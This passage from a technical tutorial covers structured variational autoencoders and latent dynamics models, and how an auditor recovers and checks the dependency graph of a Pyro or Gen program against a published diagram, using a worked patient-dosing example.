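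The result is closer to the evidence than to the prior because the evidence is twice as precise. In *Unbiased Learning of Deep Generative Models with Structured Discrete Representations*, Bendekgey, Hope and Sudderth (2023) point out that a standard Gaussian prior has the useful side effect of keeping the posterior variance below the prior variance.

The linear transition carries this estimate to the next day. If $a=0.8$, the daily noise has variance 0.36, and the patient gets no dose, the prediction for tomorrow has mean $0.8\cdot1.33=1.07$ and variance $0.64\cdot0.33+0.36=0.57$. If nobody takes tomorrow's temperature, we have no potential to multiply in, so the prediction stays unchanged until later evidence arrives.

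One round of training goes as follows:

1. The encoder takes each day's measurements separately and outputs a potential for that day's state.
2. A message-passing algorithm combines the potentials with the prior. For linear dynamics this is the Kalman smoother, which runs forward through the days and then back again, so that each day's estimate uses the whole record.
3. The program draws a latent sequence from the result and computes the ELBO as for any variational autoencoder.
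4. The gradient flows back through the emission network, the random draw and the arithmetic of the smoother. It reaches the encoder's weights and also the entries of $A$ and the noise variances.

The potentials are used only to compute $q$. The ELBO contains the real emission network, so a poor potential lowers the ELBO and training corrects it. In the deep Markov model, the inference network has to learn how to combine evidence from different days. Here the smoother combines it using the model's own transition, so inference stays consistent with the model as $A$ changes during training. Johnson and colleagues also put a prior on $A$ and the other latent parameters and learned an approximate posterior for them, which gives an auditor a range for each coefficient as well as a best guess.

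The switching model needs one more approximation because an exact posterior would have to account for every possible state sequence, and 30 states give about 590 trillion sequences over just ten frames. The SVAE therefore treats the discrete and continuous variables as independent in the approximate posterior. It runs a Kalman smoother with the dynamics averaged over the current state probabilities, then updates those probabilities given the smoothed trajectory, and repeats. The emission network takes only $z_t$ as input, so the program never has to backpropagate through a discrete sample.

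### Mice, pendulums and missing frames

Johnson and colleagues mainly used depth videos of eight mice, each filmed from above for 20 minutes. They reduced the 288,000 frames to 30 by 30 pixels. The encoder and the emission network each had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the latent space had ten dimensions. With linear dynamics, the model captured smooth changes of posture and predicted plausible short continuations. With 30 switching states, it grouped the video into short, recurring patterns, and one published example shows a mouse dropping down after rearing. The evidence for these states is mostly visual, since the paper shows frames from some of them but does not compare the segmentation with human observers' labels.

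A pendulum allows a stricter test because its true state is known. In *Revisiting Structured Variational Autoencoders*, Zhao and Linderman (2023) rendered 100 noisy videos of a swinging pendulum, each with 100 frames of 24 by 24 pixels. A single frame shows the angle but not the angular velocity, so a model can reconstruct every frame without learning how the pendulum moves. To prevent this, they hid a continuous stretch of each video during training and made the models fill it in. They then tested whether a linear regression could recover the true angle and velocity from the latent states.

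With three latent dimensions, only the SVAE's latent states contained the pendulum's angular velocity, and they explained almost all of its variance. The other models used recurrent networks for inference. No model recovered the velocity with two latent dimensions, even though the pendulum's physical state consists of two quantities. Given only the first 50 frames of a film, the SVAE also assigned higher probability to the last 50 than the other models did. Its training score, the ELBO, was comparable to theirs, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have missed these differences.

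Two consecutive linear Gaussian steps combine into another linear Gaussian step, and how the steps are grouped does not affect the result. A graphics processor can therefore combine neighbouring days in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so a sequence of 1,024 steps ideally takes about ten rounds. In the same paper's speed tests, the SVAE ran almost ten times as fast as the recurrent inference networks, although a convolutional network was slightly faster than the SVAE.

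Bendekgey and colleagues tested the switching version on missing data, using recordings of human movement and speech. They hid long stretches, had each model fill them in, and compared the results with real sequences using a Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart real and generated data lie in a classifier's features. The table gives their results for human movement, where higher likelihoods and lower distances are better.

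| Model | Log-likelihood bound | Distance, newly generated sequences | Distance, middle 60% filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAE, switching | 2.39 | 12.3 | 2.8 |
| SVAE, linear | 2.28 | 34.0 | 7.9 |
| Deep Kalman smoother | 2.31 | 136 | 9.0 |
| Stochastic recurrent network | 2.94 | 62.7 | 14.2 |
| Transformer | 2.82 | 421 | 113 |

The two models with the best likelihoods did worst at filling gaps. The stochastic recurrent network predicts each frame from the real frame before it, which greatly improves its likelihood but doesn't help it fill a gap of 150 frames. The comparison also favours the SVAE because its smoother uses the data on both sides of a gap, whereas the other models in the table only run forward and often fail to connect with the frames at the end of the gap. On speech, the switching SVAE's lead over the transformer was small, 4.9 against 5.7 for the same kind of gap.

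The discrete states in the movement data were interpretable. One state dominated recordings of people sitting, and recordings of people walking went through a repeating cycle of states.

### Why few people used it

*Revisiting the Structured Variational Autoencoder*, an earlier workshop paper by Zhao and Linderman, said that the original method had "proved impractical to use or extend" and noted that its first implementation was pure Python without GPU support. Lin, Hubacher and Khan (2018), in *Variational Message Passing with Structured Inference Networks*, traced the difficulty to the nesting of one optimisation inside another. The message passing must nearly converge in every training step, and it is efficient only for a limited class of latent models. They proposed an inference network with its own copy of the graphical structure, which is easier to train. When Bendekgey and colleagues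 tried this with switching dynamics, the model ended up using a single state.

Training also needed a lot of memory, because a program normally stores every round of message passing to send a gradient back through all of them. In a test with 50 states and 250 time steps, this took more than 48 gigabytes for large batches. Bendekgey and colleagues avoided this by computing the gradient from only the end point of the iterations. They also restored a term that Johnson and colleagues had dropped from the gradient, and trained the networks and the latent model separately before joining them. Together with a faster smoother, these changes cut the distance for newly generated movement from 34.6 to 12.3 with the same graph. Poor results from an early SVAE may therefore reflect its training and be weak evidence about its independence assumptions.

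A flexible inference network can in principle learn whatever the smoother computes, so many researchers also doubted that the structure was worth adding. Zhao and Linderman tested this on data from simulated linear systems. One of their recurrent inference networks could represent the exact posterior. With 100 training sequences, however, it did not learn that posterior, and the SVAE was the most consistent of the methods they compared.

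### What a linear transition can hide

A transition simple enough to read may be wrong, and the emission network can make the error hard to notice. Suppose that an infection grows quickly at first and then levels off, so that its severity $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes 0.10, 0.23, 0.45, 0.69, 0.86, 0.94 on successive days. No linear formula for $s$ fits these values well. But in the coordinate $z=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ the same course is −2.2, −1.2, −0.2, 0.8, 1.8, 2.8, which rises by 1 each day. An SVAE can learn $z$ as its latent variable and use the emission network to convert $z$ into the right temperatures. The model then fits perfectly, but its transition describes an infection that worsens by the same amount every day without limit. The levelling off is represented only in the emission network, which nobody can read.

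An auditor can catch this by plotting the emission network's output over the range of $z$ before interpreting the coefficients clinically. Plotting is easy with one latent dimension but much harder with ten.

Sometimes no change of coordinates can make the dynamics linear. Suppose an illness has two separate stable end points, recovery and a lasting severe state. A linear transition has at most one isolated fixed point, and a smooth change of coordinates cannot create another. The model can then fit the split only as noise, and its long-range forecasts will be poor.

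Extra latent dimensions can help with other kinds of nonlinearity, as they did for the pendulum. *RAMP* (2026), which introduces a rival method, trained an SVAE on pendulum images with only the two true dimensions. The latent states predicted the angle almost perfectly, but for angular velocity the $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.20 on the training data and −0.19 on test data, which is worse than always guessing the average. Adding a third dimension solves the problem but makes the latent states somewhat harder to interpret, because three numbers then describe two physical quantities and cannot match them one to one.

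The smoother can also hide a poor fit. In the worked update, it removed a third of the disagreement between the prior and the evidence, so inferred trajectories look more linear than the data behind them. Forecasts are a fairer test, as they were for the simulated building frame.

Switching makes the model more flexible but introduces new errors. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics*, report that switching models handle gradual changes badly and often jump rapidly between states for no real reason. *Probabilistic Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for Robust Discovery of Latent Neural Dynamics* adds that noise and nonlinearity can make existing methods give inconsistent results for signals with similar dynamics. A state in the switching matrix may therefore represent part of a curve that the model approximates with straight segments,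 rather than a distinct phase of the illness.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods relax the linear or switching assumptions and differ in how much of the interpretable structure they keep. Wang and colleagues let several linear systems act at once in varying proportions, so that one regime can fade into another. They warn that a very flexible inference network can compensate for a weak transition network, giving a good fit but less interpretable dynamics, so they give the two networks similar structures. *Structured Temporal Inference in State-Space Models* (Hashempoor, 2026) keeps Kalman-style updates for the continuous states but samples the discrete states from a neural network without an explicit Markov assumption, so it has no switching matrix to inspect.

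*RAMP* keeps the graph and replaces the message-passing formulas with learned networks. With two latent dimensions, it recovered the pendulum's angular velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.64 on test data. However, the transition is only implicit in the networks that pass the messages, so there is no matrix $A$ and no eigenvalues.

Another line of work removes the emission network, which can conceal a misfit. *Maximum Likelihood Learning of Latent Dynamics Without Reconstruction* (Hromadka, Biegun and colleagues, 2025) combines a Gaussian state-space model with a neural encoder and uses no decoder. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (Rosinski, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear dynamics that an auditor can still interpret. The transition is a Gaussian process, a flexible distribution over functions, whose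 parameters include the system's resting points and the matrix that describes the motion near each one. The eigenvalues of each matrix show whether that resting point is stable and, if so, how quickly the system returns to it.

In a simulation with two stable resting points and an unstable one between them, the method recovered all three, even when a random neural network had scrambled the observations. A model of a patient built this way could represent both recovery and lasting illness, each with its own timescale. But it would have no emission network to turn a predicted state into a temperature, so its forecasts would be harder to check against the patient's chart.

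## Recovering the graph from a Pyro or Gen program

The developers of the patient model can publish a diagram of it, but the forecasts come from a program. If the two disagree, the program determines which independences hold. A Pyro or Gen program doesn't list the graph's arrows, so an auditor has to work them out from how values move through the code.

### Sample statements, addresses and traces

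*Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (Gorinova, 2022) characterises probabilistic languages by two features that ordinary languages usually lack: declaring random variables and observing data. Pyro adds both to Python. *Pyro* (Bingham, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes Pyro models as Python functions with two extra commands. `pyro.sample` draws a random value, and `pyro.param` registers a number that training can adjust. A shortcut, `pyro.module`, registers all of a neural network's weights at once.

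A typical sample statement is

```python
T1 = pyro.sample("T_1", Normal(m, s))
```

The string `"T_1"` is the address, which names the random variable in the model. `T1` is an ordinary program variable that holds the drawn value, and later code can overwrite it. The two names don't have to match. Running the program once produces a trace, a record of the value at every address. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel, 2018) describes the trace as a dictionary with the addresses as keys.

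We can also compute the model's density at a trace by running the program again, using the recorded value at each sample statement instead of drawing a new one, and multiplying the densities together. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (Böck and Cito, 2026) defines the meaning of a program this way. Conditioning on data, for example with `pyro.condition(patient, data={"T_1": temp})`, fixes the values at some addresses but doesn't change the graph's arrows.

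Gen, a language built on Julia, has the same notions in a different notation. (In both languages the inference network can be a separate program with its own graph.)

| Notion | Pyro | Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | `pyro.sample("T_1", Normal(m, s))` | `{:T_1} ~ normal(m, s)` |
| Address | a string | usually a Julia symbol, such as `:T_1` |
| Trainable numbers | `pyro.param`, `pyro.module` | `@param` |
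| Data | `obs=` or `pyro.condition` | a map from addresses to values, passed to `generate` |

### The patient model, line by line

Here are the first two days of the patient model in Pyro, without the second day's dose, which affects nothing until day three. Each network returns a mean and a standard deviation.

```python
 1  def patient():
 2      pyro.module("nets", nets)
 3      D1 = pyro.sample("D_1", Uniform(0., 1.))
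 4      I1 = pyro.sample("I_1", Normal(0., 1.))
 5      K1 = pyro.sample("K_1", Normal(0., 1.))
 6      T1 = pyro.sample("T_1", Normal(*nets.temperature(I1)))
 7      C1 = pyro.sample("C_1", Normal(*nets.creatinine(K1)))
 8      m, s = nets.infection(I1, D1)
 9      I2 = pyro.sample("I_2", Normal(m, s))
10      m, s = nets.kidney(K1, I1)
11      K2 = pyro.sample("K_2", Normal(m, s))
12      T2 = pyro.sample("T_2", Normal(*nets.temperature(I2)))
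13      C2 = pyro.sample("C_2", Normal(*nets.creatinine(K2)))
```

To find the parents of a random variable, we start from its sample statement and work backwards. Böck and Cito's algorithm does this automatically:

1. Take each program variable in the statement and find the lines that could have set its current value.
2. If such a line is a sample statement, add its address to the parents and stop there, unless the address itself was computed from other variables. In that case, trace those too.
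3. If the line is an ordinary assignment, repeat the search for every variable on its right-hand side.
4. If a line sits inside an `if` or a loop, also trace the variables in the condition.

| Address | Variables in the statement | Source of their values | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `D_1`, `I_1`, `K_1` | none | | none |
| `T_1` | `I1` | line 4 | `I_1` |
| `C_1` | `K1` | line 5 | `K_1` |
| `I_2` | `m`, `s` | line 8, from `I1` and `D1` | `I_1`, `D_1` |
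| `K_2` | `m`, `s` | line 10, from `K1` and `I1` | `K_1`, `I_1` |
| `T_2` | `I2` | line 9 | `I_2` |
| `C_2` | `K2` | line 11 | `K_2` |

These are the arrows in the developers' diagram. But if someone deleted line 10, the program would still run, and line 11 would use the values of `m` and `s` from line 8. Kidney function would then depend directly on the dose and no longer on its own past.

The program has nine sample statements, and its density is a product of nine factors. Silvestri, Fertig and colleagues state the general rule in *Embedded-Model Flows* (2021) that a program with deterministic control flow is equivalent to a directed graphical model.

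### Branches

Suppose the hospital halves the maximum dose when a patient's creatinine is high, and a developer adds this rule to the program:

```python
top = 1.0
if C1 > 2.0:
    top = 0.5
D2 = pyro.sample("D_2", Uniform(0., top))
```

Creatinine does not appear in the sample statement for `D_2`, but it determines the value of `top`. The graph therefore needs an arrow from `C_1` to `D_2`, and the claim that nothing about the patient influences the dose is now false.

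Pyro's built-in drawing tool, `render_model`, would miss this arrow. According to its source code, Pyro runs the model once, tags each sampled value with its address, and carries the tags through later calculations. It then computes the log-probability at each sample statement and reads the parents from the tags. Python's `if` reduces the comparison `C1 > 2.0` to a plain true or false, and `top` is a plain number, so the tag is lost. Böck and Cito report that a related Pyro method, which uses the same kind of tracking to reduce noise in gradients, does not support dependencies through control flow.

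A second Pyro function, `get_dependencies`, lists only latent parents. If the model is already conditioned on the doses, the output will omit the arrow from `D_1` to `I_2`, so the auditor should run the function on the unconditioned model.

### Loops and computed addresses

Real programs use a loop and build the addresses as they run:

```python
def patient(N):
    pyro.module("nets", nets)
    I = pyro.sample("I_1", Normal(0., 1.))
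    K = pyro.sample("K_1", Normal(0., 1.))
    t = 1
    while t <= N:
        D = pyro.sample(f"D_{t}", Uniform(0., 1.))
        pyro.sample(f"T_{t}", Normal(*nets.temperature(I)))
        pyro.sample(f"C_{t}", Normal(*nets.creatinine(K)))
        i, k = nets.infection(I, D), nets.kidney(K, I)
        t = t + 1
        I = pyro.sample(f"I_{t}", Normal(*i))
        K = pyro.sample(f"K_{t}", Normal(*k))
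```

The order of the lines matters because `I` holds today's infection at the top of the loop and tomorrow's at the bottom. If the program called `nets.kidney` after drawing the new infection, tomorrow's kidney function would depend on tomorrow's infection instead of today's.

For 30 days this program draws 152 random variables, counting the state it generates for day 31, but it has only seven sample statements. Böck and Cito prove that a program with $K$ sample statements always has a density with $K$ factors, even if loops let it create an unlimited number of variables:

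$$p(\text{trace})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(\text{trace}).$$

Their proof unrolls the loop into an endless chain of copies, which contains no cycles. It finds one factor for each copy of a statement, then multiplies the factors that came from the same line. In the patient program, the factor for the infection line therefore contains the infection transitions for all 30 days.

If a program has no loops and each sample statement has its own constant address, each factor is a conditional distribution for one variable, so the result is a Bayesian network. In general, loops and computed addresses give only a Markov network, an undirected graph that connects any two variables in the same factor. In a Markov network, $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$ if every path from $A$ to $B$ passes through $C$, but the network usually shows fewer independences than a directed graph does.

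For the patient loop, the Markov network connects the infection on each day to the infection on every other day, so the graph no longer shows the Markov property. It also connects `D_1` to `I_1`, because the infection line uses both doses and infections. An auditor could no longer see from the graph that the dose was drawn independently of the patient's condition. But no factor contains both a dose and a kidney variable, so the graph still implies that the doses are independent of kidney function and creatinine, given the infection on all days.

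Böck and Cito measured how much dependence structure their analysis can miss when a program contains a loop. They used the analysis to speed up an inference method that changes one variable at a time and recomputes less of the density when the dependences are known. On a hidden Markov model written with a loop, the analysis concluded that each state affected all later ones, and inference ran 1.4 times as fast as without it. When they replaced the loop with fifty copies of its body, inference ran 13 times as fast, about the same as with dependences written by hand.

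An auditor can likewise write out three or four days of the patient model with constant addresses, which recovers the exact arrows for those days. Later days have the same arrows as long as the loop treats every day alike, so the auditor should check the loop for conditions such as `if t > 7`.

Arrows from each day's temperature to all later variables are sometimes correct. For example, if the loop runs until the patient's temperature falls below 38 degrees, each day's temperature determines whether any later day exists.

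The direction of an arrow can also change from run to run. In one of Böck and Cito's examples, a hurricane hits two cities, A and B, in random order, and the damage in the first affects how well the second prepares. A's damage therefore affects B's preparation in some runs, and B's damage affects A's in others. Each run is free of cycles, but a graph covering both orders has one, so no Bayesian network with these variables can show all the dependences.

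Computed addresses create a further dependence. In `pyro.sample("dose_" + drug, ...)`, the value of `drug` determines which random variable exists. If `drug` was sampled, it becomes a parent of every variable this line can create.

Gen's static modelling language lets an auditor avoid analysing loops. It has no control statements and handles repetition through constructs such as `Map`, for independent repeats, and `Unfold`, which passes the result of each step to the next. In a patient model written with `Unfold`, tomorrow's variables depend on the past only through what today's step returns. The auditor still has to check that return value, because if it includes the total dose so far as well as $I$ and $K$, tomorrow's variables can depend on earlier doses in a way the diagram does not show.

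### Missing arrows and false arrows

Böck and Cito prove that their analysis is sound. This means that if we change the trace at any address the analysis did not list for a factor, the value of that factor stays the same. The analysis can list a dependence that does not exist, but it cannot miss one that does. For example, it would report that `m` depends on `b` in

```python
if b == 1:
    m = 1.0
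else:
    m = 1.0
```

An extra arrow is a safer error for an audit than a missing one, since a graph guarantees independence only through its missing arrows. If the analysis finds no arrow from dose to kidney function, the program has none, but if it does find one, someone has to check whether the dependence is real. Pyro's tracking can miss real dependences, as it did with the dosing rule, so an arrow missing from its drawing still has to be checked.

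The proof covers a small formal language, and Böck and Cito's software analyses programs in their own research language. An auditor of a Pyro program therefore has to translate the model or follow the algorithm by hand. The proof also assumes that a function call's result depends only on its arguments, which Python does not enforce.

### Checking an independence with types

*Conditional independence by typing* (Gorinova, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) uses a type checker to try to prove a claimed independence in a program written in SlicStan, a variant of the statistical language Stan. Every variable gets one of three levels, L1, L2 or L3. Information may flow from L1 to the other two levels, but not between L2 and L3. If the program passes the type checker, the L2 variables are conditionally independent of the L3 variables given the L1 variables.

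Suppose we want to prove that the first day's measurements add no information about the second day once we know the first day's state and dose. We put `I_1`, `K_1` and `D_1` in L1, the measurements `T_1` and `C_1` in L2, and everything from the second day in L3. Every statement in the two-day program then uses either L1 and L2 or L1 and L3, so the program passes the type checker. If a developer also passed `T1` to the infection network, line 8 would mix L2 with L3 and the type checker would reject the program.

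Rejection does not prove that the variables are dependent, because this system too can count dependences that have no effect. The system can also prove only independence statements that include every variable in the program. It cannot prove that `D_1` and `I_1` are independent, because this holds only if we leave out `I_2`, which depends on both. Gorinova and colleagues give an example with the same structure. The system also gives each array a single level, so if a program stores all days of infection in one array, the system cannot separate the past from the future. The Bayesian network from a written-out program shows both independences.

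### How network calls blur the graph

Böck and Cito's algorithm, Pyro's tags and the type system all treat the output of a function as depending on every argument. This matters most for neural networks, because developers often pass them one large vector:

```python
state = torch.stack([I1, K1, D1])
m, s = nets.infection(state)
```

All three methods would now report an arrow from kidney function to infection that they would not report with separate inputs. The arrow is false if the network's output does not depend on `K1`, for example because a fixed mask sets the weights on `K1` to zero.

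If one sample statement draws the entire state as a vector, as in a deep Markov model, the addresses and tags can't show which components affect which.

Some dependences don't appear in the arguments at all:

- **Memory inside a network.** A recurrent network may store its last hidden state as an attribute and use it in the next call. The call `nets.kidney(K1, I1)` looks harmless, but if the infection network writes to the same memory, the dose can reach kidney function through it. Pyro's tags may reveal this, as long as no step converts the stored value to a plain number.
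- **Random draws without an address.** Code can call PyTorch's random number generator directly, and dropout layers do so in training mode. If two networks use the same draw, their outputs are dependent, but the graph has no node to explain it.
- **Data used directly.** A model that conditions on temperatures through `obs=temps[0]` can also pass `temps[0]` to the infection network. The measurement now affects the next state, but the code reads it as an input rather than as the value at `T_1`, so tracing addresses does not find the arrow.
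- **Random weights.** `pyro.module` treats weights as fixed numbers, which adds no nodes. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are random variables with addresses of their own. If every day uses the same weights, they are parents of every day's state, and today's state no longer separates past from future unless we also condition on the weights.
- **Missing values.** When some measurements are missing, Pyro can fill them in through an option called `obs_mask`. This adds a latent variable whose address ends in `_unobserved`, and the published diagram may not include it.

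Batch normalisation, a common type of neural network layer, can connect variables that belong to different patients. In training mode, it subtracts the current batch's average from each unit's value and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a unit has the values 0, 1 and 2 for three patients. The average is 1, so the layer gives the second patient 0. If only the third patient's value changes, from 2 to 5, the average becomes 2, the standard deviation becomes 2.16, and the second patient's output falls to −0.46.

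Developers usually process many patients together inside a `pyro.plate`, which declares them independent. In training mode, however, a batch normalization layer uses the mean and variance of the whole batch, so one patient's values affect another's. Pyro's dependency functions record which address depends on which, but they do not check for this dependence between patients. If the batch consists of one patient's days, the layer connects past and future days. In evaluation mode the layer uses stored averages, which removes the coupling, so the model in use can have a different graph from the model in training.

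### Checking code against a published diagram

The following procedure combines reading the code with a direct test. The test changes one value in a trace and checks which factors respond.

1. List every sample statement with its address, and match each address to a node in the diagram. Search for random draws that bypass `pyro.sample`, and for places where the code reads the data directly.
2. Write out three or four days without a loop, using constant addresses. Trace the parents of each variable backwards, including those that enter through conditions.
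3. Open the code of each network. Check what goes in, whether it stores anything between calls, and whether it contains dropout or batch normalisation.
4. Record a full trace and compute the log-probability at every address twice. If the two results differ, the program has randomness or memory outside the trace.
5. Change the value at one address, keep all others fixed, and see which log-probabilities change. Changing `D_1` within its range should affect only `I_2`, and changing `K_1` should affect only `K_1` itself, `C_1` and `K_2`. Repeat this with several values and with fresh random weights, because training can make a real connection too weak to notice.
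6. Run several patients together in both training and evaluation mode. Change one patient's values and check that the other patients' log-probabilities stay the same.
7. Compare the arrows with the diagram. An arrow that appears only in the code can invalidate a published independence claim, and the developers should either remove it or correct the diagram. An arrow that appears only in the diagram does not invalidate any independence, but the model cannot represent the effect it stands for.

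A test with a few values can miss a branch that rarely runs, such as a dosing rule for extreme creatinine levels. The backward trace in step 2 finds such a branch even if no test triggers it. But the test in step 5 can find a hidden memory that the trace through the arguments would miss.

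## Reading off what the graph guarantees for any network weights

Once the code and the diagram agree, the auditor can tell which of the developers' five claims follow from the arrows and which depend on training. Two follow from the arrows. The first is that the dose affects creatinine only through the variable called infection, which holds because every directed path from dose to creatinine passes through that variable. The second is the Markov property, meaning that today's infection and kidney function contain everything in the patient's past that matters for tomorrow. The arrows do not determine whether a higher dose reduces the infection, whether the "infection" variable measures infection, or whether the inference network is accurate.

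### Independences that training cannot break

D-separation is sound for any distribution with the graph's factorization, so the independences it finds hold before training, after training, and after a training run that went wrong. For the patient model, one of them is

$$p(K_3\mid I_2,K_2,D_1)=p(K_3\mid I_2,K_2).$$

Kidney function on day three is independent of the dose on day one, given both latent variables on day two, infection and kidney function. Conditioning on infection alone is not enough. Suppose two patients have the same infection on day two, but only one had a high dose the day before. If the drug works, that patient probably had a worse infection on day one, which may have damaged the kidneys. In the graph, this is the path $D_1\to I_2\leftarrow I_1\to K_2\to K_3$. Conditioning on $I_2$ opens the path, and also conditioning on $K_2$ blocks it.

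A clinician can object to this equation without seeing the network weights. It implies that two patients with the same infection and kidney function on day two have the same outlook for their kidneys, even if one received a large dose of gentamicin on day one and the other received none. The graph also makes the first dose independent of kidney function and creatinine on day two, without conditioning on any other variable, because the only path from dose to kidneys takes two days. If the drug harms the kidneys within a day, the model cannot represent that effect, however much training data it has.

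### Which networks a forecast depends on

Geiger and colleagues' method for finding which parameters affect a query also works when the parameters are network weights. They give each variable an imaginary parent that stands for the parameters of its conditional distribution. If the known variables d-separate this parent from the variable we want to forecast, the forecast doesn't depend on those parameters. The patient model uses the same infection network every day, so that network's weights become one imaginary parent with an arrow to infection on each day after the first.

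| Forecast | Networks that can affect it |
|---|---|
| Creatinine on day 2, given the dose on day 1 | kidney, creatinine |
| Creatinine on day 3, given the doses on days 1 and 2 | infection, kidney, creatinine |
| Temperature on day 3, given the doses on days 1 and 2 | infection, temperature |
| Creatinine on day 2, given the dose on day 1 and the temperature on day 2 | all four |

An auditor who only has to approve the temperature forecast in the third row doesn't need to check the kidney network. This advantage disappears in the last row. A fever on day two is evidence about the infection on day one, which affects the kidneys on day two, so the calculation needs the infection and temperature networks as well. Hospital forecasts would normally use the whole chart, and then all four networks usually matter.

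### Finding the network that changed

Suppose the developers retrain the model, starting from the old weights, and the new version gives different forecasts. Every weight has moved a little, so comparing weights is no help. But both versions have the same graph, and the divergence between their joint distributions $P$ and $Q$ splits into one term per conditional:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{j}\mathbb E_{\mathrm{Pa}(x_j)\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_j\mid \mathrm{Pa}(x_j))\,\|\,Q(x_j\mid \mathrm{Pa}(x_j))\big)\Big].$$

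*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses this sum to trace a change in a distribution to particular conditionals. A conditional that did not change contributes exactly zero, even if upstream changes altered the distribution of its variable.

For Gaussian conditionals, each divergence inside the average has an exact formula:

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}+\frac{\sigma_P^2-\sigma_Q^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}+\frac{(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}.$$

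Bhattcharyya, Gajjala and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Sparse Fixed-Structure Gaussian Bayesian Networks*, derive the average of this expression for linear models. With neural networks, the auditor simulates patients from the old version, runs both versions of each network on the simulated parents, and averages the results. Over ten days, the comparison might look like this:

| Network | Change in the new version | Divergence per use | Uses | Total |
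|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | mean 0.3 higher, variance still 0.36 | 0.125 | 9 | 1.125 |
| Kidney | none | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Temperature | standard deviation 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 0.030 | 10 | 0.295 |
| Creatinine | none | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The infection network accounts for 79% of the 1.42 total. The new version also predicts different creatinine levels, but the zeros show that the cause is upstream of the kidney and creatinine networks.

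The terms also limit how much any forecast can have changed. *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result, to show that an unchanged conditional can't increase a divergence passed on from its parent. Pinsker's inequality, which Bhattcharyya and colleagues use, converts a divergence into a bound on the difference in probabilities. If the total divergence were 0.02, no event's probability could differ between the two versions by more than $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$.

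This comparison can go wrong in three ways. The most serious for models with latent variables is that the two versions may use different latent scales. A model trained from scratch might represent a severe infection by a low number where the old model used a high one. Its forecasts could be identical to the old ones, yet the sum would show large differences in every network that uses infection.

The terms also depend on how often each combination of parent values occurs, as Budhathoki and colleagues point out. Suppose the means of the two infection networks differ by 1, with variance 0.36, but only for very severe infections. The local divergence for those infections is 1.39. If 1% of patients have them, the term is only 0.014, but in an intensive care unit where 20% do, it is 0.28. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) deals with this by averaging over several interventional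 distributions. An auditor could similarly simulate patients who start with severe infections.

The exact sum holds only for the joint distribution. For one variable, such as kidney function on day three, we can swap in the new networks one at a time and record how the forecast changes, but the change attributed to each network depends on the order of the swaps. Suppose the infection and kidney networks are both linear. A unit of dose lowers the next day's infection by 0.5 in the old version and 0.8 in the new one, and a unit of infection lowers the next day's kidney function by 0.3 in the old version and 0.5 in the new one. A unit of dose therefore raises kidney function two days later by the product of these effects, which is 0.15 in the old version and 0.40 in the new one. Swapping the infection network first attributes 0.09 of the increase to it, and swapping it second attributes 0.15.

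Budhathoki and colleagues average over all orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Here the Shapley value is 0.12 for the infection network and 0.13 for the kidney network. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses the same procedure, with differences in means instead of divergences. The number of combinations doubles with each added network, but four networks need only 16.

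Swapping relies on the model's modularity:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)=\prod_{j\in S}\tilde P(x_j\mid \mathrm{Pa}(x_j))\prod_{j\notin S}P(x_j\mid \mathrm{Pa}(x_j)),$$

where $S$ lists the conditionals that the engineer replaces. If the hospital buys new thermometers, the developers can fit a new temperature network and leave the other three alone. The model's joint distribution of doses, infection, kidney function and creatinine stays exactly the same. However, the posterior for a patient with a given temperature does change, so the inference network needs retraining.

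### What the arrows leave open

An arrow permits a dependence but does not guarantee one. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, prove that for every graph some distribution has exactly the independences the graph displays, but a trained model's distribution may have additional ones.

Two effects can cancel, as *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) notes. Suppose the developers accept the clinician's objection and add an arrow from dose to kidney function. A unit of dose now lowers kidney function by 0.2 the next day, and three quarters of that loss remains a day later, an effect of −0.15. The same dose also reduces the infection, which by the earlier figures raises kidney function by 0.15 on that second day. In a linear model, the dose and kidney function two days later are then independent, although two paths connect them and the drug harms the kidneys.

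Deleu cites a theorem that such coincidences have probability zero if we choose the parameters of the conditional distributions at random from a continuous range. The theorem is less reassuring for neural networks. Many use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If all the weights and biases feeding the second hidden layer are negative, every unit in that layer outputs zero, and the network returns the same distribution for all inputs. Small changes to the weights do not alter this, so the arrows into the variable the network models have no effect across a whole region of weight settings.

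The independences also hold only for a fixed set of weights. Suppose the developers are unsure which of two trained versions is right and give each equal probability. In version A the drug works and kidneys are robust, and in version B the drug does nothing and kidneys are fragile. Two patients have the same mild infection and the same kidney function on day two, but only one received the drug on day one.

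For the treated patient, version A makes the observed state four times as probable as version B does, so A now gets 80% of the weight. For the untreated patient, the two versions make the observed state equally probable, so each keeps half the weight. If A predicts kidney failure on day three with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5, the combined forecasts are 0.18 for the treated patient and 0.30 for the untreated one. The combined forecast therefore depends on the dose, although neither version's own forecast does.

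### How much a latent variable can carry

Conditional independence given the latent state restricts a model more when the state can hold less. We can measure this with mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the state $z_t$ separates past from future and has $n$ possible values, then

$$\mathrm{MI}(\text{past};\text{future})\le \mathrm{MI}(\text{past};z_t)\le \log_2 n.$$

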